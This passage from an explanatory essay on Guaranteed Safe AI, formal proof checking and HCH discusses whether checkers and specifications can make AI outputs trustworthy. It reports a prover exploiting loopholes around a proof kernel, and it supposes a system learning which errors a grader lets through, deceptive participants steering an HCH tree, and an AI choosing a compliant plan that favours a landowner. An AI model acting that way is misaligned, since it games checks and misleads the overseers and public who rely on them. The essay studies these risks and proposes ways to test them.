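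Nora Ammann, who now directs the British programme, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a safety proof may need only a model that predicts a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, instead of simulating a body. Because this test is cautious, it would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

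The same caution could make a housing model useless. A forecast that rents will end up between 30% lower and 40% higher is probably true, but it doesn't help the council choose a policy. Ammann concedes that the approach is poorly suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out. Tenants' moves might average out across a city, but the decisions of two or three large developers wouldn't. A reader commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would build a reliable, cautious model of human psychology, which seems an even harder question than the one about viruses. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes verifiable models of an AI system's effects among its research goals but says that sound ones remain hard to build.

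The programme that Ammann directs has moved towards problems that are easier to formalize. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple explains that AI had improved faster than expected, so the programme dropped its plan to develop specialised AI and put the money into tools for formal modelling and proof. Dalrymple's preferred first test was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems. Ammann's 2026 plan also starts with cybersecurity and lists energy, transport and epidemiology as later possibilities. Ammann writes that as proving becomes easier, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people will need better ways to check those.

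For scientific models, Ammann suggests checking for consistency instead of correctness. This more modest check would still help the council. It could reveal that one model measured a rent cut against today's rents while another used a forecast, but it couldn't show that the forecast was right.

### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". Their evidence includes a test in which leading AI agents wrote research papers and expert reviewers rejected them. A research paper lacks most of the same conditions as the housing report, including an exact goal. Reinforcement learning may also widen the gap, because rewards are easy to compute and reliable where a program can check the answer. But the test doesn't show which missing condition caused the rejections,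 and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it with newer models.

The size of the gap also depends on how researchers measure it. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, note that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to specify and grade automatically, and that their scores can overstate or understate what AI can do in practice. Yes-or-no grading can also hide improvement. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving the same research-reproduction task to 12 models from a three-year period. Success seemed to arrive suddenly, but a finer scale showed steady progress years earlier. The first models' attempts were so far off that a checking program would have had nothing to grade. Some tasks that look impossible to check may therefore become checkable as models improve, though this is more likely for reproducing a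 result, which has a known answer, than for advising a city.

### What checked provers show about HCH

Users can trust a proof that passes a sound checker even if the prover was trying to deceive them, because the kernel rejects every false proof. A prover can still exploit loopholes in the program around the kernel, as LongCat-Flash-Prover did, but once a stricter program closes them, users can ignore where a proof came from. The success of recursive provers is therefore almost no evidence that the provers are trustworthy, because the method doesn't require them to be.

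HCH requires trustworthy participants. Each person in the tree relies on the answers from below, so one participant who wants a particular result could change the final answer. Deliberate errors are also worse than accidental ones, because a grader that accepts 5% of ordinary mistakes may accept nearly every mistake from a system that has learned which ones get through.

A system that must prove its plan meets a specification can still choose among the plans that do. If 1,024 housing plans satisfy everything the council asked for, the system could pick the one that most benefits a particular landowner, and the checker would accept it. In answer to critics, Ammann proposes requiring a second proof that the solution is the only one. The system can then either give that solution or refuse, which leaves it very little room to steer the outcome. Where that is too strict, the rules could limit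 how many solutions the system may choose from. The problem is much smaller for pure mathematics, where a theorem is equally true whichever proof the system finds.

The provers do support one of the ideas behind HCH, that workers who each see only a small part of a problem can together solve one that is too large for any of them. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 29,511 pieces is an example, although the agents that wrote it also shared a platform and could search each other's work. This doesn't settle whether an unchecked tree would deserve trust, but theorem proving could help to answer that question. Researchers could run a tree of models on problems with known formal statements, hide Lean's results from the models while they work, instruct a few of them to mislead the others, and then use Lean to count how many false claims reached the top.
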